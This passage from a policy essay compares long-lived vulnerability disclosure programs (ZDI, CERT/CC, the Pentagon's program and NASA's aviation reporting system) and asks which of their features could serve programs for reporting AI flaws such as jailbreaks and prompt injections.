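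ZDI kept its purpose both times it was sold. When it buys a zero-day, a flaw that has no fix yet, ZDI's owner can build a filter that protects paying customers while the supplier works on a patch. *15 Years of the Zero Day Initiative* (Gorenc, 2020) describes this as part of the original plan. Mick McCluney, a Trend Micro executive quoted by ChannelLife New Zealand, called ZDI "one of the best tools we have to stay ahead of cybercriminals". A new owner that wanted to sell the filters had a good reason to keep buying the flaws.

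This is also a good arrangement for researchers. ZDI's staff check the report and make an offer, and the researcher gets paid after accepting it. According to Zero Day Initiative's *About Us*, ZDI contacts the supplier only after paying the researcher, so a slow fix doesn't delay the reward. Researchers can choose public credit, a pseudonym or anonymity.

The supplier normally has 120 days to fix the flaw, after which ZDI may publish a limited warning. Childs (2025) reports in *Looking Back at the Trend ZDI Activities from 2024* that 9.7% of the 1,741 advisories ZDI published in 2024, or about 170, described flaws that still had no fix.

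ZDI had paid over $25 million to more than 10,000 researchers by 2020, according to SecurityWeek's *ZDI Shares "Crazy" Stories on 15-Year Anniversary*. In 2024 it paid about $3.5 million for 148 flaws at Pwn2Own, its hacking contest, on top of its ordinary purchases. Its own researchers found just over 40% of the flaws it published that year, so it doesn't depend entirely on outsiders.

The surge in submissions in 2026 strained ZDI much more than either change of owner seems to have. By late April, submissions that month were already 490% higher than in April 2025, according to data in Creative Collaboration's *AI has led to a zero-day bug discovery crisis* (2026). In May, Pwn2Own Berlin turned away researchers with working attacks, for the first time in the contest's 19 years. Security Point Break's *Pwn2Own Finds an AI Problem of Its Own* (2026) reports that some of them published their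 findings instead.

Turning people away kept the contest manageable but moved part of the risk to the public. ZDI was still buying flaws in October, when it paid $1,262,000 for 98 of them at Pwn2Own Ireland (Gibson, 2026, *TrendAI Zero Day Initiative awards over $1,2m at Pwn2Own*). The categories included AI infrastructure and AI coding agents. ZDI spent 18% more in total than at the Irish contest two years earlier, but about 15% less per flaw.

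### The CERT Coordination Center

The US Defense Department's research agency founded the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University in 1988, shortly after a program called the Morris worm disrupted a large part of the early internet. The center doesn't pay for reports. It helps researchers reach suppliers, especially when one flaw affects many products. It normally publishes flaws after 45 days, whether or not a fix is ready.

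Reporters can ask the center to withhold their names from the supplier, or they can receive public credit. The center's staff decide which cases need their help and can leave simple ones to the reporter and the supplier.

The Department of Homeland Security took on much of the funding for the center's public role after 2003, and its agency CISA later became the main sponsor of the center's vulnerability work. The government has kept paying because it needs a technically skilled body that competing suppliers will trust. The university also does other research for the government, so the center doesn't have to support a whole institution by itself.

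Gold Eagle may be a harder test, because it sends more reports into the center's system without clear funding for extra analysts.

### The Defense Department's disclosure program

The Pentagon opened a permanent disclosure program in November 2016, a few months after its first bounty contest. Anyone can test the systems it covers, but the program doesn't pay for reports. The department promises not to pursue legal action against people who follow its rules.

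The Defense Department pays for its vulnerability disclosure program because the flaws are in its own systems. Its Cyber Crime Center judges the reports, and the office that owns each system fixes the flaws. This division of labor helped the program cope in 2021, when it expanded from public websites to all publicly accessible systems.

By May 2021 the Pentagon's program had received over 29,000 reports, more than 70% of them valid. The total passed 50,000 in March 2024, which implies about 7,400 reports a year between those dates. An unpaid program can therefore attract many useful reports, although the Pentagon has many systems to search and prestige that few software projects can match.

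### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

In December 1974 an airliner crashed into a hill near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly avoided crashing. That airline had warned its own pilots, but the industry had no good way to pass the warning to other airlines.

The FAA set up a reporting program in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. The FAA then paid NASA, which had no power to punish them, to run the system. NASA began taking reports in April 1976. Its analysts remove names and other identifying details before they add a report to the database.

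Reporters also get limited immunity. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and files a report within 10 days, the FAA will normally not fine the pilot or suspend their licence, though it can still record the violation. The immunity doesn't cover crimes, accidents, or pilots who have had another violation in the past five years.

The FAA keeps funding the Aviation Safety Reporting System because the agency needs to hear about dangers that people would otherwise hide. In the late 1990s the system handled about 30,000 reports a year on a budget of roughly $2 million, or about $67 per report. It now receives around 100,000 a year. Analysts read every report but analyse only some in full, which has let the system grow without adding work per report. They warn the organisations that can fix a problem and leave the fixes to them.

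### Which explanations hold up?

| Possible reason for lasting | Long-lived cases that fit | Cases that contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| The sponsor benefits directly | Mozilla, Google, ZDI, Defense Department, FAA | The CERT Coordination Center lasted without a commercial or operational benefit of this kind; TYPO3's bounty ended despite one |
| A protected budget line | None clearly | All six lasted without a known one |
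| Several sponsors | Mozilla at first | The other programs lasted with one main sponsor; the Internet Bug Bounty paused with several |
| Separate sponsor and operator | Aviation system, CERT Coordination Center | The other four lasted without it; Node.js lost its rewards despite it |
| Adjustable rewards | Mozilla, Google, ZDI | Three programs pay nothing; the Internet Bug Bounty could adjust its rewards but still paused |
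| Non-cash benefits | All six, most clearly the aviation system | Huntr and TYPO3 offered credit but still ended their rewards |

The most common feature of the institutions that have lasted is a sponsor that benefits directly from the reports. This probably explains why ZDI survived two sales while Huntr lost its open-source program within a year of its most recent sale. ZDI's owner uses the reports ZDI buys in a product it sells, whereas Huntr's owner, Palo Alto Networks, seemed to have less use for reports about open-source code.

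But a direct benefit isn't enough to keep a program running. TYPO3, an open-source project for managing websites, stood to benefit from reports about its own code. In September 2026, it ended its public bounty immediately because it had spent the year's budget and could no longer sustain the program. Google's open-source rewards also covered Google's own products.

The benefit can also shrink if the sponsor can find the same flaws without outsiders. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) reports that an AI agent the company built in early 2026 found a flaw in Chrome's code that people had missed for more than 13 years. Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026), a list of security fixes in an October version of Chrome, begins with six critical flaws for which it shows no reward. Google found one of them, and the others came from OpenAI's security tool and from Xinyang Ge, whom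 one entry identifies as an Anthropic employee working with Claude.

That is only the start of a list of 353 fixes, and Google still paid $10,000 for a less severe flaw further down. But if AI companies report the worst flaws for free and in-house tools catch the ordinary ones, sponsors will have less reason to pay independent researchers. Google and Mozilla have responded by shifting their rewards toward work that automated tools do badly.

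A protected budget guards well against political cuts, but TYPO3's experience shows that it may not help in a surge of reports. A fixed budget of $50,000 pays for 50 rewards of $1,000, and the fifty-first reporter gets nothing unless the program has a reserve or can lower its rewards. CVE lasted for more than 26 years without a protected budget, on money the government had to keep renewing.

Separating the sponsor from the operator seems to matter more for a program's credibility than for its survival. Pilots trusted NASA because it couldn't punish them. Firefox researchers have less to fear from Mozilla, so its more open process may be enough to earn their trust. Separation left Node.js dependent on someone else for its rewards, and they ended when that party decided to stop them.

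Adjustable rewards help sponsors control their spending only if the sponsors can also adjust the workload. If Google halves a reward and receives just as many reports, it saves nothing on triage. Mozilla requires a reproducible test, ZDI limits the number of contestants, and NASA analyses only some reports in full, all of which reduce the work. curl's small team had no comparable way to avoid reading what people sent.

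This ability to limit work fits the long-lived cases better than most of the explanations in the table. The Defense Department is a weak example, though, because it coped partly by spreading the work among many offices. Google's open-source program is a more serious exception, since it had tightened its rules months before it closed. The explanation also comes from these cases, so they aren't an independent test of it.

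Non-cash benefits are useful even when they don't keep a bounty program running. curl, Node.js and TYPO3 stopped paying bounties but kept accepting reports, and TYPO3 still credits researchers and publishes CVE identifiers. A reporting channel is cheaper to maintain than a reward program, and closing it would leave maintainers to learn about flaws from attackers or the press.

### How much can six survivors prove?

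These programs are famous partly because they lasted, so their shared features may have nothing to do with their survival. If every program had a 5% chance of closing each year, about 36% would still be open after 20 years through luck alone. If the chance were 10%, about 12% would still be open.

Five of the six sponsors benefit directly from the reports, but this is weak evidence that such sponsors help programs last, because most companies with bounties pay for flaws in their own products. If 80% of all programs had such a sponsor and it made no difference to survival, a random group of six programs would still include at least five with such a sponsor about 66% of the time. A fair test would need a list of all the programs that started in a given year, including those that closed quietly.

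The programs also differ widely in size. The security company Sophos paid $59,400 for its 2025 reports, according to Sophos' *Bug bounties in the Mythos era*, while Google paid almost 290 times as much. Sophos offers up to $80,000 for a single flaw, so one top award would have more than doubled its spending. Google's top Android reward of $1.5 million is about 9% of what it paid in 2025. A large program can pay an unexpectedly large award that would use up a small program's budget, even if both have the same rules.

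Government programs have another advantage over those run by AI companies, which could fail or be sold within five years. The FAA and the Defense Department don't face competitors or takeovers, and neither can easily abandon the activity that produces the reports. The aviation reporting system has lasted 50 years partly because people still fly and the FAA still regulates flying.

### Which features could transfer to AI flaws?

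**Permission to report without pay** would be the easiest practice to transfer to AI. A developer could run a permanent channel like the Pentagon's for all AI flaws, including jailbreaks, and change its paid bounties as budgets and models change. Researchers would then know where to report a flaw even when no reward covered it. A developer can order fixes to its own models, just as the Pentagon can order its offices to fix their systems, but whoever ran a channel shared by several developers would not have that control.

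ZDI's way of paying could also work here, and Mozilla's 0DIN already does something similar for AI models. A security company that protects businesses' AI agents might pay for prompt injections because it could use each one to improve a filter it sells.

A security company has little commercial reason to buy reports of jailbreaks that get a chatbot to help with biological weapons, because most of the people at risk are not its customers. It also can't put a filter on a chatbot that another company runs.

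ZDI's deadline would also be harder to apply to jailbreaks. The threat of publication works for software because most suppliers can produce a fix within 120 days, and a limited warning gives users some chance to protect themselves. An AI developer may not be able to block a jailbreak completely in that time, and the public can't install a defence against it. After the deadline, a coordinator could inform the government and other developers instead of publishing the method. This would put less pressure on the developer but wouldn't help attackers.

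**Public price lists** depend on flaws having a clear severity. Google and Mozilla can offer a set amount for escaping a browser's sandbox, the barrier that keeps a malicious website away from the rest of a computer. Some AI agent failures are similarly clear, such as sending a private file to a stranger. Bad medical advice and biased answers are much harder to price in advance, because the harm depends on who asked and what they did next.

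AI developers that test their models automatically may want a waiting period for in-house tools, like Mozilla's, so that they don't pay for flaws they were about to find anyway. But researchers would have to take the company's word that its tools had found the same jailbreak. To address this, a developer could publish a dated digital fingerprint of each internal finding. The fingerprint wouldn't reveal the attack, and the developer could later show an independent reviewer that the finding matched it.

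The aviation reporting system is the best model for handling harmful AI behaviour that has no clear severity or quick fix. Its analysts can learn from a hundred similar reports even if none proves a fault by itself. Before the crash that led to the system, one organisation knew of the danger and the others didn't, which can also happen when a jailbreak works on several companies' models.

Such a system might be affordable for AI. At the aviation system's late-1990s cost per report, roughly doubled for inflation, handling 10,000 reports a year would cost about $1.3 million. But checking an AI flaw could take much longer than reading a pilot's account, and the flood of machine-written reports could be worse.

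Unlike cash, immunity gives people little reason to invent incidents, because a pilot who did nothing wrong gains nothing from protection against punishment. Pilots value immunity because the FAA controls their licences. No regulator licenses AI researchers, and the nearest equivalent is a developer's safe harbor.

Immunity could work better for people who use AI in regulated jobs. For example, a hospital employee who relied on a model's mistaken advice might report it to an independent body if the health regulator promised not to punish an honest error. The regulator would need legal authority to make that promise, and someone would still have to persuade the developer to change the model.
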